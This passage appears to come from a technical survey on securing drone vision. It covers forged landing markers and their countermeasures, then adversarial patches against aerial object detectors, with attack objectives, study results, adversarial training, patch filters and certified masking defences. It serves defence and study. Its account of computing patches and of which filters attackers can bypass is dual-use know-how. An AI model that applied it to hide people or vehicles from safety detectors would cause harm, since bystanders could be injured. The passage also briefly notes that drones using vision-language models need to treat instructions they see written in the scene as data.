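Researchers have published little on attacks against marker-based landing. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) comes closest. In that study, a drone lands by an ArUco marker, and the attacker alters the camera images so that the marker appears in a false position. The attack calculates the marker's centre and side lengths in the image so that its position and apparent size both fit the false flight path. It also falsifies the drone's other readings to match. The drone came down in the wrong place without triggering the anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag inconsistent readings.

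This attacker has already broken into the drone's data, so the study is weak evidence about what someone with only a printer could do. But it shows that a consistency check protects a drone only if the attacker cannot falsify both of the things it compares. No published trial seems to have measured how often a printed copy diverts a landing drone. Given the geometry, an unprotected reader would almost certainly accept the copy, but whether the drone is diverted also depends on the autopilot's other checks.

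In *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024) surveyed 40 models of indoor delivery robots and found that five (12.5%) use markers on the ceiling. They included the markers in their map of the system but did not attack them. For their experiment, they reverse-engineered and modified one robot's control app.

Markers are cheap, which appeals to the builders of such robots. Hinderer, Scheffler and Yang (2025), in *Investigation of ArUco Marker Placement for Planar Indoor Localization*, point out that a robot needs only one simple camera and some codes printed on paper, so it is easy to cover a large area. The risk of forgery seems acceptable in a locked warehouse. Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, argues that forgery is unlikely there because the operator controls every tag, but that it becomes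 a real concern in public places. Hospitals, hotels and restaurants, where indoor delivery robots work, resemble public places more than locked warehouses.

### Signed messages

A digital signature lets a drone check who wrote a message. The operator computes the signature from the message with a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key. Without the secret key, a forger cannot produce a valid signature for a new or altered message. But a forger can photograph a valid code and print a copy, which passes the check because it contains the same message and signature.

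The operator can make a copied code harder to use elsewhere by signing the pad's coordinates along with its number. A drone that compares those coordinates with its own satellite position will reject a copy in another street, though it may accept one a few metres from the original. Issuing a new code for each order also limits how long a copy made from a photograph will work.

Signatures need more space than a fiducial marker has. A common type takes 512 bits, while the AprilTag has 36 data cells. A QR code 41 cells across can hold the signature and a short message. If the delivery drone's pad carried such a code at a width of 0.5 m, each cell would span 1.2 pixels from 10 m. A moving camera probably needs at least three pixels per cell, so the drone could read the code only from about 4 m or lower. It would have to use a fiducial marker to approach, then hover to read the QR code before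 landing. It should also check that the marker and the QR code are positioned relative to each other as they were printed, or a forger could lay a copied marker next to a genuine QR code.

The drone needs no new equipment for this, but the operator has to protect the secret key and replace it if it leaks. Some landings will fail because dirt, glare or a gust during the hover makes the fine cells unreadable. Signatures add little for a delivery drone whose destination is set before take-off, because the operator can load the pad's code and coordinates directly. They are more useful for a drone that must accept pads it has no record of.

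### Codes that change

A forger's photograph of a code is useless if the code has changed by the time the forger displays the copy. Li proposes showing AprilTags on an electronic screen or with lights so that they can change. His example is a bus with a tag on its roof, which cameras at a junction use to locate it. If the cameras detect a second vehicle with the same tag, they report the duplicate, and the bus switches to another tag and sends them the new tag's number. An imitator might watch the bus and copy the change, so the bus switches tags and the cameras take the picture at an exact moment set in advance. Li describes the scheme but does not test it.

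The delivery drone and its landing pad could share a secret and a clock, and each could use them to compute the next code. With 587 codes, a forger who guesses has one chance in 587 of matching one reading and about one in 200 million of matching three in a row.

Relaying a code is a greater threat than guessing it. A forger could film the genuine pad and repeat its code on a second screen a moment later. *SyncGait* (2025), a proposal to identify a parcel's recipient by the way they walk, considers a similar attack: an attacker's drone deceives the recipient into walking for it, and the attacker passes the motion data from the recipient's phone to the genuine drone. Li's agreed moment makes a relay harder because the copy has to appear before the drone takes its picture. A camera that records 30 frames a second and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second may delay the copy by up to 50 milliseconds.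 The drone would therefore have to take its picture within a few hundredths of a second of the change. A forger with faster equipment could shorten the delay, so timing doesn't rule out a relay.

Somebody could also carry the screen next door, and the changing code would not reveal the move, because it proves only which pad the drone is looking at.

Each pad needs a weatherproof, sunlight-readable screen, a power supply and an accurate clock instead of a printed sheet. The screen can also improve landings. *Dynamic Markers* (2017) proposed a display that changes the marker's size and shape to suit the drone's distance. Lamps that flash a secret sequence around a printed marker would be cheaper. Ten on-off signals a second would allow about a billion possible sequences in three seconds. The lamps would have to be part of the marker's border, since a forger could otherwise place a copy of the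 marker beside the genuine lamps.

Strict rules for checking changing codes could cause many missed landings. If the drone reads each code correctly 95% of the time and requires three correct readings out of three, it will refuse a genuine pad in 14% of attempts. If it requires three out of five, it will refuse one in about 0.1% of attempts, and the chance that a forger succeeds by guessing rises only to about one in 20 million. These figures assume that errors are independent, but glare on the screen could spoil all five readings at once.

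Other researchers are trying to make markers that nobody can copy. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) describes markers made of tiny reflectors that respond in ultraviolet or infrared light with a particular polarisation. A forger would need special equipment even to see them. But the paper acknowledges that a fake might still mislead a robot that looks only from a distance, and suggests regular close inspection by a dedicated robot. A landing drone is easier to fool than an inspection robot because it has to decide from several metres up. It would also need a special camera to read the markers. Skysong Innovations' *Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* (2025), a licensing notice for work at Arizona State University, advertises unpowered markers that resist tampering and verify identity. The notice mentions field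 tests but gives no results, so these claims are hard to judge.

### Comparing size with height

A drone can detect a copy of the wrong size if it has another way to measure its own height. With the 1.0 m copy, the marker reader gives a height of 5 m while a laser rangefinder gives 10 m, so the drone can abort the landing.

The drone must allow some disagreement, because marker readings are imprecise even on a genuine pad. The recharging drone described earlier had a height error of 32 cm at 4 m, or 8%. If the delivery drone tolerates 20%, it rejects copies narrower than about 0.42 m or wider than about 0.63 m. A copy of exactly the right size always passes, so the check protects the drone's distance estimate but can't detect that a marker is in the wrong place.

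*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) rates the cost of depth checks and of combining a camera with lidar, a scanning laser, as medium. A drone without a rangefinder can still estimate the marker's true width $w$ from how fast it grows in the image. If the marker spans $p_1$ pixels at first and $p_2$ pixels after the drone has descended by $\Delta$, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels, then

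$$w = \frac{\Delta}{f\,(1/p_1 - 1/p_2)}$$

The 1.0 m copy spans 100 pixels from 10 m and 125 pixels from 8 m. The calculated width is therefore 2 / (1,000 × 0.002) = 1.0 m, which reveals the copy. The drone can measure its descent with the barometer that most autopilots already have. An error of 20 cm over those 2 m would change the calculated width by 10%, which is still accurate enough to detect a marker twice the expected size.

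Missed landings would come mainly from pads on steps, tables or roof edges, where the rangefinder may measure the ground beside the marker. Tall grass and puddles could also distort the rangefinder's reading. The operator can reduce these errors by comparing the two heights only when the drone is directly above the pad.

### Accepting a marker only where it belongs

The drone can calculate the marker's location from its own satellite position and the marker's position relative to it, then compare that location with the pad's coordinates. This lets it reject a copy in a garden 15 m away without new equipment. A copy can still pass if it lies within the position error the drone tolerates.

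Suppose satellite position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 m in each horizontal direction. The share of genuine pads that fall outside a circle of radius $r$ is then $e^{-r^2/(2 \times 1.5^2)}$. A 5 m circle rejects about 0.4% of genuine landings, and a 3 m circle rejects 13.5%. The wider circle is better for deliveries, but a copy 3 m from the genuine marker would usually pass. A correction signal from a ground station can shrink the circle to well under a metre, but this requires better receivers and a service that is not available everywhere.

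The check has to use a satellite position that the marker has not already influenced, so operators using PX4's experimental landing module should limit how large an offset it may correct. Recipients who put their own landing mat in a different spot each time will also cause refusals.

Two markers with the same number in view are another warning sign, and a drone can easily check for them. A forger can avoid this check by covering the original. According to *Fractal markers*, a proposal for nested markers, even a small obstruction makes an ordinary square marker undetectable. Olson's line search tolerates some hidden edges, but no reader can detect a marker when a cloth covers the whole pad.

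On a landing pad with nested markers, the drone also needs to check that the small marker is in the right place inside the large one before switching to it. Otherwise, a forger needs to copy only the small marker and lay it nearby. In *Embedded ArUco*, Khazetdinov, Zakiev and colleagues (2021) put a small marker inside a large one and achieved an average landing accuracy of 2 cm in simulation. Designers are still working on scalable landing pads, as in *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026).

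Some developers replace the conventional marker reader with a neural network to reduce missed landings. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) notes that fog, sun glare, shadows and low resolution make markers harder to detect, and describes neural networks as a more robust alternative. That may well be true in bad weather, but neural networks are also vulnerable to patterns computed to fool them, a weakness that conventional readers mostly avoid. A reasonable compromise is to use the network to locate possible markers and still require the conventional decoder to read their codes.

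### Codes that cannot give orders

Some robots treat a marker as a command. Ubiquity Robotics' *Fiducial Markers* describes floor stickers for a transport robot in which each number corresponds to a manoeuvre. The user can move the stickers, or print markers on paper after changing some settings on the robot. This is convenient in a factory, but anyone who can reach the floor can redirect the robot. Olson mentions an older example in which people showed robots cards that meant "follow me" or "wait here".

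A delivery drone can avoid this by treating whatever it decodes as data, not commands. Its mission plan, sent over an authenticated link, already specifies where to land and which code to expect. A matching code may confirm that landing but must not start another one, change the destination, release the parcel early or switch off a check. The software should read only the fields it expects from a QR code, reject messages that are too long and never open a link. Drones that use a vision-language model also need to treat written instructions they see as data, though this is harder to enforce.

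The rule needs no equipment and doesn't make the drone reject genuine pads. However, ground staff can no longer send a drone to another pad by putting down a sign, and have to use the authenticated link instead. The rule also doesn't protect against a copy of the expected marker, so the other defences have to handle that.

| Forgery against the delivery drone | Signed code without coordinates | Changing code | Size compared with height | Place within 5 m |
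|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-sized copy 15 m away | Passes | Stopped unless relayed | Passes | Stopped |
| Right-sized copy 3 m away | Passes | Stopped unless relayed | Passes | Usually passes |
| Double-sized copy on top of the pad | Passes | Stopped unless relayed | Stopped | Passes |
| Genuine pad moved 3 m | Passes | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |

For most civil deliveries, the expected code, the size check and the 5 m circle seem the best value, since they need at most a rangefinder. A changing code makes sense at busy pads that have power, where somebody might have a reason to place a copy of the code a few metres away. Bolting the pad down is the cheapest way to stop somebody moving it.

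Nearly all refusals will be false alarms. Suppose the checks together refuse 1.5% of genuine landings, and one delivery in 100,000 meets a forged marker. In 100,000 deliveries, the drones would refuse about 1,500 genuine pads and meet one forged marker. A refusal should therefore trigger a safe response that causes little disruption, such as climbing and trying once more, then flying home if that fails. The drone also needs this fallback because anyone can cover the marker with a cloth.

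## Hardening an object detector against printed patterns

A drone can check a landing pad's code, size and position because the operator knows them in advance. It has no such details to check for the people, cars and animals that a detector has to recognise, whatever they are wearing or carrying. Developers can harden the detector by training it on attacked images, by erasing suspicious patterns from an image before the detector processes it, or by running the detector on several partly covered copies of the image.

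### How a detector scores its boxes

YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that several aerial studies use, divides the image into grids at three levels of fineness and predicts three boxes for each grid cell. For an image 256 pixels square, that makes 4,032 boxes, most of them over empty ground. Each box has an *objectness score* from 0 to 1, which is the network's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind, and a score for each possible label. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold, typically 0.5. If several remaining boxes surround the same car, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

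A patch hides an object only if it pushes the object's score below the detection threshold. If a patch cuts a car's score by 40%, a car that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.54 and is still detected, while one that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.48 and is missed. The delivery drone could use a threshold of 0.3 when it checks whether anyone is below. It would then report more people who are not there, but a false alarm causes only a short delay, whereas missing a person could lead to an injury.

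Many studies report *average precision* (AP), which ranges from 0 to 100% and falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

### How an attacker computes a patch

To hide a car, an attacker has to lower the detector's scores for all the boxes around it, since a single remaining box reveals the car. The attack therefore targets the highest score in the image. The attacker pastes a trial pattern onto photographs of cars, runs the detector, and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the pattern's pixels.

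A pattern fitted to one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem with *expectation over transformation*, which optimises the average result over many random changes in the view. At every step the attack draws new changes at random, such as another angle, distance or brightness, and computes the gradient through them. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied the idea to cars seen from above. With the average written out, their objective is

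$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_j\, s_j\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\Big] + \delta\,\text{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\text{TV}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $x$ a photograph, $t$ a random change in the view, $A$ the step that pastes the changed pattern onto the photograph, and $s_j$ the objectness score of box $j$. The constants $\delta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. NPS, the non-printability score, sums the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. TV, the total variation, sums the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns.

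Smoothness also makes the attack stronger, up to a point. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothness term for strips pasted around cars. Without the term, the patch cut the cars' objectness scores by 33% on average. A moderate weight cut them by about 80%, and a very heavy one, which left the pattern almost uniform, cut them by 47%.

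Distance and printing both limit which patterns can work. From 40 m up, each pixel of the delivery drone's camera covers 4 cm of ground, so the camera averages away any finer detail. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

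Having to make one patch work on any vehicle from any view reduces the attacker's success more than either limit. Shrestha and colleagues showed this on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate 2 m patch for each of 24 views, every patch succeeded. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of the 24 cases, or 42% when it also had to be printable. An attacker who knows the car, its location and the drone's height can get closer to 100% success than one who must prepare for any view.

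An attacker can also use the same method with a different loss to raise the score of a chosen label, so that the detector reports a person where there is only a printed sheet. Such a patch in a customer's garden would stop the delivery drone from descending.

Nobody has shown that the dazzle paint on Russian trucks comes from a calculation of this kind.

### What patches do to aerial detectors

The field grew out of work on security cameras. Thys and colleagues (2019) hid people from a detector with a printed cardboard patch. Den Hollander and colleagues (2020) computed patches to fool aerial detectors but tested them only by pasting them into images.

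Du and colleagues printed their patch on a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 m, put it on the roofs of three cars, and filmed them from a drone at 60 m and from a building at 40 m. They had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. From the drone, the blue car's average objectness score fell to 21% of its value without the patch, the grey car's to 51% and the white car's to 75%. The blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so the differences may be due to the light as much as to the cars.

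These figures are changes in score, and a drone misses a car only when the car's score falls below the detection threshold. In one pair of pictures, two cars that had scored above 0.9 dropped to 0.32 and 0.40, so a drone with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed both. A car whose score fell to 75% of 0.9, or about 0.68, would still be detected.

The outdoor trial also compared patched cars only with bare ones, not with control cars that carried an arbitrary printed sheet. In the digital tests for the same car park, random patterns cut the scores by 51% and computed ones by 88%, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof.

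Woo and Lee included such a control. On images taken from about 40 m, their YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 56.2% without patches, 20.0% with random patches on the roofs and 6.0% with computed ones. Random patches therefore caused 72% of the loss that computed patches caused. These results come from pasted patches. Their table of outdoor results repeats the numbers from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second outdoor trial.

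The choice of measure also affects how strong a patch appears. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while training a patch weakens it, because the roof patch then cut objectness by 54% instead of 73%. But average precision fell slightly further with the weather-trained patch, to 4.1% instead of 6.0%. Anyone judging a detector's safety should rely on the objects it finds, because the drone acts on those.

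Shrestha and colleagues found that their computed decals had almost no effect on detectors. They placed a 2 m square decal on simulated vehicles seen from 19 to 63 m, and counted only vehicles that the detector had found without the decal. RetinaNet, the detector used to compute the decal, missed 5.1% of these vehicles with the printable version and 3.4% with an ordinary printed design of the same size, so the computation added 1.7 percentage points. Across four detectors and two sets of colours, it added at most 2.6 points.

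They also printed the decal for die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that matched the simulated heights. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 test pairs despite the decal. With no successes in 21 trials, the true success rate $p$ could still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

at 95% confidence. The result therefore rules out a patch that works most of the time under these conditions, but not one that works in a tenth of cases. The decal did succeed once at a shorter distance, which lay outside the range of the test.

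| Test | Detector and height | Roof patch | Without patch | With an uncomputed pattern | With the computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, outdoors | YOLOv3, drone at 60 m | 1.19 × 0.84 m, printed | Score set to 100% | Not tested outdoors | 21%, 51% and 75% of the score |
| Woo and Lee, digital | YOLOv3, about 40 m | Modelled on a 1.19 × 0.84 m print | 56.2% AP | 20.0% AP | 6.0% AP |
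| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated | RetinaNet, 19–63 m | 2 × 2 m | 100% of counted vehicles found | 96.6% found | 94.9% found |

Several differences may explain the gap between these studies. Du and colleagues computed each patch on pictures of the scene where they would use it. Shrestha and colleagues required one decal to work on unseen vehicles, at many heights and angles, and to resemble an ordinary cargo design. They computed it against a segmentation model as well as detectors, which may have made it less effective against detectors. Their result is therefore better evidence about a general-purpose decal than about the strongest patch someone could prepare for one car park.

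On this evidence, a defender cannot rely on height for protection. Against the segmentation model in the same study, the attack's success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 m to 4% at 50–63 m, but a delivery drone has to descend through the lower heights. The effect on the detectors was too small at every angle to show a trend.

### Patches against unknown models

Patches often lose much of their effect on a detector other than the one used to compute them. Du and colleagues note that the patches Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2 worked poorly on YOLOv3, and that attacks did not transfer well in either direction between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

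But the loss is hard to predict. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the printable decal raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points on the segmentation model used to compute it, by 1.7 points on a larger model of the same family, and by 59.6 points on an unrelated model. The last model was already fragile, since an ordinary decal made it fail in 17% of cases.

Keeping the delivery drone's model secret therefore helps against some patches, but the operator cannot know which ones. A useful test would include patches computed on several other detectors as well as on the drone's own. If patches hardly work even on the detector they were computed on, as with RetinaNet here, their weak results on other detectors are little evidence about how well patches transfer.

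### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* puts attacked images into the training set, with the correct boxes, and makes new attacks as the model changes. For patches, developers solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{d}\; L\big(f_\theta(x + d \odot M),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $y$ for the correct boxes and $L$ for the loss. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying it with the change $d$ confines the attack to the patch. The inner maximum finds a harmful patch for the present weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it.

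The inner step takes a lot of computation for detectors because an image may contain many objects, each with many possible patch positions. *IPG* (2025) calls it impractical to compute a new patch for every training step. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by getting the gradients for the patch and the weights from the same calculation. It reports that training then takes about as much computation as training without attacks.

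The method picks a random position for a patch inside each object's box, divides the patch into small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradient. The position has to vary because a detector could otherwise learn to find the object by finding the patch. The method also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each value by at most 4 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Training includes the noise because some attackers, instead of using a patch, print a computed texture on clothing that covers most of the body. Training on small patches alone gave poor protection against such clothes. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch size, the detector became less robust, perhaps because the larger patches destroyed most of the information about the object.

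With both patches and noise, a Faster R-CNN detector kept an average precision of 60.2% against one kind of adversarial clothing, 29.7 points better than the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another. Li and colleagues tested the method on attackers who knew the defence, which makes these figures more credible than results on a fixed set of old patches. But the tests involved people seen from roughly eye level. A person seen from above covers few pixels and has a different shape, so the delivery drone's developers would have to repeat the training and the test with aerial images.

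This defence adds no computation in flight, which is a great advantage on a drone's small computer. The network stays the same size and still runs once per image. It usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images, because it can no longer rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to manipulate. A developer should measure that loss on small and distant people in particular, since an overall average can hide it.

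An attacker can respond to adversarial training by computing a new patch against the hardened weights, but the patch works less often. No adaptive attack defeats adversarial training outright, the way some attacks disable a filter. A new patch may work much better, however, if it is larger than the training patches or covers a different part of the object.

### Finding and erasing the patch

A developer can leave the detector unchanged and put a filter in front of it that looks for patches and blots them out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such filters on 11 detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 94 patches and 94,000 images, mostly of people at ground level, and computed each patch with full knowledge of a detector but not of the filter. The figures below show average precision in detecting people under attacks meant to hide them.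 The lowest value is the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

| Filter | What it relies on | Mean AP | Lowest AP | When the attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | A generative model of clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Areas whose content does not fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely holds |
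| NAPGuard | A network trained to detect patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | Smoother patches get past it |
| Adyolo | A network trained to detect patches | 63.1% | 26.6% | Vulnerable |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually disordered pixels | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
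| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | A generative model with random steps | 56.2% | 12.0% | Relatively robust |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard more than doubled the mean, but of the three, only PAD also worked well against attackers who knew the filter. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. At a descent speed of 1 m per second, the delivery drone would travel 30 m before PAD finished its first image, and the drone's small computer would probably need longer. SAC is the fastest of the nine but among the easiest to beat. NutNet combines good results with fairly high speed, so it looks like the most practical choice, provided that it passes a test by an attacker who has a copy of it.

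Zheng and colleagues explain why some filters resist attack better than others. LGS detects abrupt changes in brightness, which an attacker can avoid with little loss of effectiveness by adding a smoothness term to the objective. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that patches seem to need to work, so a patch that avoids them becomes weaker. PAD contains a large, complex model that makes gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender's random steps disturb the gradient. Obstructing the gradient is the weakest of these protections, because an attacker may be able to approximate the gradient or improve the patch by trial and error.

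Patches from aerial attacks may also be harder to find. Shrestha and colleagues point out that a decal meant to work from a height contains little of the fine detail that a filter like LGS detects, but they did not test the idea.

Filters also work less well against natural-looking patches, such as those resembling dogs or cartoon figures. In the results Zheng and colleagues list, no filter raised average precision against these patches by more than about 13 points, and DIFFender lowered it by 6 points in one case. The patches also did less damage to begin with, so there was less precision to recover. The filters failed because these patches differed as a whole from those they had been trained to recognise. Earlier researchers had blamed a lack of fine detail, but in the benchmark, fine detail differed little between natural-looking and other patches.

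A filter can also make detection worse. YOLOv7, one of the newer detectors in the benchmark, kept a mean of 65.1% under attack with no filter. NutNet lowered this to 63.7% and DIFFender to 56.5%. In tests with printed patches and a phone camera, PAD did worse than several other filters because it often mistook people for patches. This is dangerous for a delivery drone because a filter that paints over a person in a brightly patterned shirt can cause the same accident as a successful attack.

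The drone can limit this risk by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and avoiding every person found in either. A person erased by the filter would still appear in the original. This method takes two detector runs plus the filter, and it produces more false alarms.

The accuracy with which a filter outlines the patch is a popular measure, but it can mislead developers who are comparing such products. In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A filter may outline most of a patch correctly and still leave enough of it to hide the person.

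Newer defenses repaint the patch instead of erasing it. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to regenerate the picture with harmless content in place of the patch. It reports the best overall results against both patches that hide objects and patches that create them, and strong resistance to adaptive attacks. Other groups would need to confirm these results, and diffusion models usually need many passes per picture, which a small onboard computer can hardly handle.

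Adversarial clothing is difficult for any filter to handle, because erasing the clothing also erases most of the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in the physical world.

### Why retraining on a new pattern wears off

Suppose that the operator finds a printed sheet on a roof, photographs it from many sides and retrains the detector on the pictures. In the formula for adversarial training, the inner maximum disappears and a fixed pattern $d_0$ takes its place:

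$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x + d_0 \odot M),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The new weights handle $d_0$ well, but the calculation does nothing to lower the loss for any other pattern, and the attacker can run the original attack again on the new weights. Humphreys expects the same cycle for painted trucks, although a painter can switch to a new design without any calculation.

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the filters on their large, varied set of patches, then tested each on two kinds of pattern that the set did not contain. SAC's average precision rose from 4% to 71% on one kind and from 34% to 64% on the other. Adyolo's rose from 18% to 22% and from 8% to 38%. Training on a varied set therefore helps with new patterns, but how much it helps depends on the filter, and a few photographs of one captured sheet do not provide that variety.

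Retraining on a captured pattern is still worthwhile, since copies of it may turn up elsewhere. The operator should retrain on all the earlier patterns as well, because a network that trains only on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones. The benefit lasts longer if the operator encrypts each update so that nobody can recover the new weights from a crashed drone.

An attacker who gets a copy of the new model can probably respond faster than the operator did. The operator had to test the model on ordinary scenes and install it on every drone, while the attacker only has to repeat a calculation and print the new pattern.

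### Masking with a proof

A *certified defence* ends this cycle within stated limits, because it has a proof that covers every possible patch up to a certain size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang and colleagues, 2021) is a certified defence for image classifiers, which give a single label to the whole image. It covers parts of the image with plain masks and checks whether the label changes.

The masks must satisfy one condition: wherever the patch lies, at least one mask hides it completely. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later paper on the same family of defences, gives the rule for square masks. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least

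$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. Take an image 224 pixels wide and a patch of up to 32 pixels, which fills 2% of it. Six mask positions in each direction, 33 pixels apart, are enough if each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks, and each hides about 8% of the image.

The program classifies 36 copies of each image, each with a different mask. If all the labels match, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all the two-mask versions of a copy get the same label as that copy did with one mask, the program returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

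To see which images this protects, testers take a clean image with a known label and try every single mask and every pair:

$$36 + \frac{36 \times 35}{2} = 36 + 630 = 666$$

If the classifier gives the correct label for all 666 combinations, no patch within the size limit can change the final answer for that image. Wherever the patch lies, one of the masks hides it. The copy with that mask looks exactly as it would without the attack, so the classifier labels it correctly.

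If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore be correct. If the majority is wrong, the copy with $m^*$ disagrees with it. Adding any second mask to that copy gives one of the 666 combinations already tested, so every resulting label is correct and the program adopts it. A copy with a wrong label always fails the same test, because one of its second masks is $m^*$, which hides the patch and restores the correct label.

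One wrong answer among the 666 invalidates the proof, even if no real patch could exploit that error. The proof does not depend on what the attacker knows, so an adaptive attack cannot break it within the limits.

The share of test images that pass is the *certified robust accuracy*, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch that fills 2% of the image, leaving more than a third with no guarantee. The defence reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly because its developers train the classifier on images with squares cut out, which prepares it for the masks.

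The size limit applies to the patch's share of the image, so a printed sheet can exceed it as the drone descends. In a frame of one million pixels, a square patch at the 2% limit is about 141 pixels wide. A half-metre sheet appears that wide to the delivery drone's camera from 3.5 m up, so the proof covers the sheet only above that height.

Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must hide more of the image. Cutting the number of masks from 36 to nine reduces the number of combinations from 666 to 45, but each mask must then be 96 pixels wide and covers 18% of the image. The classifier has to recognise objects with up to 37% of the image covered. *PatchCURE* treats this as a trade-off between robustness, clean performance and the amount of computation.

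If the drone's computer needs 20 milliseconds to classify one image, the first round of 36 masks takes 0.7 seconds, and one disagreeing copy adds another 0.7 seconds. Running all 666 combinations would take 13 seconds, but only the testers on the ground need to do that for every image.

### From one label to many boxes

A drone that watches for people needs to know where they are, which a single label does not give. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to detectors. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, covers each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on every partly covered image. Wherever the patch is, some of these images hide it completely, and the detector may still find the object in the visible part. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes and removes duplicates in a way that cannot delete a box the proof relies on.

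The proof applies to individual objects. For every position the patch could take, testers check whether the detector finds the object in at least one half-image without the patch. If it always does, no patch within the stated limits can hide that object. The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so a patch may still make the detector report a person who is not there.

An object far from the patch is easy to protect, because a line can divide the image between them. If the patch is on the object, the detector has to recognise the object from the part on one side of the line. For example, if a car 4.5 m long has a patch 1.2 m long in the middle of its roof, a line just in front of the patch leaves the front 1.65 m of the car, which spans about 41 pixels from 40 m. Most detectors have had little training on such fragments seen from above.

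Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against a strong attack that put one patch in each image. ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NutNet raised it to 87.4%. But NutNet's figure applies to attackers who ignored the filter, and ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds against all attackers within its limits. The 69.2% was measured against one attack, and the share of people covered by the guarantee may well be much lower. With two patches in the image, ObjectSeeker still reached 68.9%, though the number of half-covered images it must search rises steeply with the number of patches.

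The test used 30 lines. If there are 30 in each of two directions and each line gives two half-images, the detector must run 120 times per picture, which takes 2.4 seconds at 20 milliseconds per run. This is too slow for steering and is one reason Li and colleagues consider certified methods impractical. But a delivery drone that hovers before releasing a parcel could run the check once, as a last search for people below.

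The earlier certified method DetectorGuard checks whether the detector's boxes account for every sign of an object in the image, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). If they do not, it raises an alert instead of repairing the result. On clean images it performs almost as well as an ordinary detector. Its average precision in the benchmark, 68.5% for YOLOv3 with one patch, is close to ObjectSeeker's. An alert suits a drone that can climb away safely, but an attacker who only wants to prevent deliveries may be satisfied with triggering it.

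*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that list everything in an image without drawing boxes. Such a classifier may suit the delivery drone's last check better than a detector does, because a certified "yes" or "no" on whether anyone is below would be enough before the drone lowers a parcel. The amount of computation again depends on the number of masks.

Attackers can get around all these proofs by using a larger sheet, or more sheets, than the developers allowed for. Adversarial clothing also gets around them, because every half-image that shows the wearer also shows the pattern.

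## Protecting a drone that follows a person or vehicle

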